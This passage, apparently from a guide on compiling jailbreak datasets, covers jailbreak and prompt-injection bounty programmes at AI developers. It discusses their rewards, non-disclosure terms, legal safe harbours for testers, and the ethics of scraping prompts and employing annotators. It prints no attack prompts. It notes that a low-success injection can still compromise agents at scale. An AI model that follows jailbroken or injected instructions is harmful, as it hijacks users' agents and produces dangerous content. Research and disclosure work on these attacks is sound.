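According to an article in AI Frontiers, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific way to report jailbreaks as of August 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google directed people to the feedback buttons in its products, which let users flag a response but not describe the method behind it. Gleave, one of the article's authors, runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so the authors have direct experience of these channels and an interest in changing them.

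OpenAI's main programme for safety flaws doesn't cover jailbreaks either. At its launch in March, it accepted prompt injections only if they hijacked a user's agent at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). A hidden instruction that works on one agent in five wouldn't qualify, but an attacker who reached ten users with it would have an 89% chance of hijacking at least one agent if each attempt were independent.

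OpenAI handles jailbreaks through private programmes that researchers must apply to join. It now runs one continuously for biology and has doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. SecurityWeek reports that the company's general safety programme pays up to $7,500. Its top reward for an ordinary security bug is $172,000, for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

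Participants in OpenAI's private programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers their prompts, the responses and their findings. Anthropic's programme for finding jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has similar terms, and participants need permission to discuss even those Anthropic has fixed. According to AI Frontiers, these agreements don't clearly allow testers to warn other companies about an attack that also works on their models. Someone planning to publish a collection should therefore read the terms before submitting anything from it.

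Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing such an agreement, tell other affected companies about it, and publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. But the programme pays nothing and covers only one model and one kind of harm.

The UK government has encouraged more programmes of this sort. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute saw the new bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic as potentially useful for reducing the risk. According to Professional Security, the two bodies also published suggested principles for running such bounties, based partly on the institute's experience of judging a Gray Swan contest.

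### Legal protection and suspended accounts

A tester can break a company's terms of service simply by asking for harmful content. The company may then close the account or, in principle, sue. Losing the account can stop a researcher's unrelated work with the same model.

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for people who test models in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules. A legal safe harbour is the company's promise not to sue them. A technical safe harbour protects their accounts from suspension for the testing. To stop malicious users from claiming protection, the company could let trusted universities or nonprofits authorise testers, or it could suspend accounts as usual but offer researchers a clear way to appeal.

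The authors based their account of these problems largely on informal discussions among themselves and colleagues. They cite researchers who lost access without warning, and describe others who limited their work or shared results only with close contacts because they feared losing access too. These cases show that the problem exists, but not how many researchers it affects.

Progress since then has been uneven. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Later that year, Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67% of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI problems, compared with 18% of the others. If a policy excludes jailbreaks, its safe harbour may still not protect someone who tests for them.

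In January, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, introduced standard wording for companies' promises to AI researchers. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support testers if someone else makes a claim over authorised work. The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls. A shop that adopts the wording can authorise tests of its support bot, but it can't make the promise on behalf of the underlying model's supplier. HackerOne's announcement doesn't mention suspended accounts, though an exemption from the terms might prevent some suspensions.

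The law only partly protects researchers. CyberScoop notes that the US Department of Justice decided four years earlier to stop seeking charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy covers security flaws, and a model that writes something harmful may not legally count as having one. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten state bills on advanced AI and found that none includes a safe harbour for security research that uses AI.

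### Scraped users, annotators and licences

Shen and colleagues reported results for groups of users, not individuals, and didn't try to identify anyone. Their institutional review boards, which check the ethics of research, didn't regard the work as research on human subjects because it used publicly available data and involved no contact with users. The invitation-only Discord servers are a difficult case because some users on them had asked each other not to share prompts more widely.

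Removing usernames may not make the data anonymous, because anyone who searches for a distinctive prompt may find the original post and its author. A compiler can reduce this risk by publishing templates instead of full posts and by removing names and other personal details from the text. It is also reasonable to leave out posts that users have since deleted, even if the compiler keeps a private copy to support the published results.

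Annotators can give consent, unlike users whose text is scraped. Gao told annotators what they would read, made participation voluntary and let them stop at any time. These precautions are evidence of consent, but they don't show that the work caused no distress, because Gao didn't measure how it affected the annotators. A compiler can further reduce the risk of distress by letting annotators refuse particular subjects, limiting how long they work at a time, and asking them to label no more responses than the analysis needs.

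Licences set out how others may reuse a collection. Gray Swan licenses its charts and their data, except data from other organisations, under CC BY 4.0, which allows reuse with credit. In a merged catalogue, each source may have its own terms, and the compiler generally can't license text that belongs to someone else. Recording a licence for each entry lets the compiler remove one source without withdrawing the whole collection. Code that downloads each source separately, as Gao's does, avoids redistributing the text but stops working if the source disappears.
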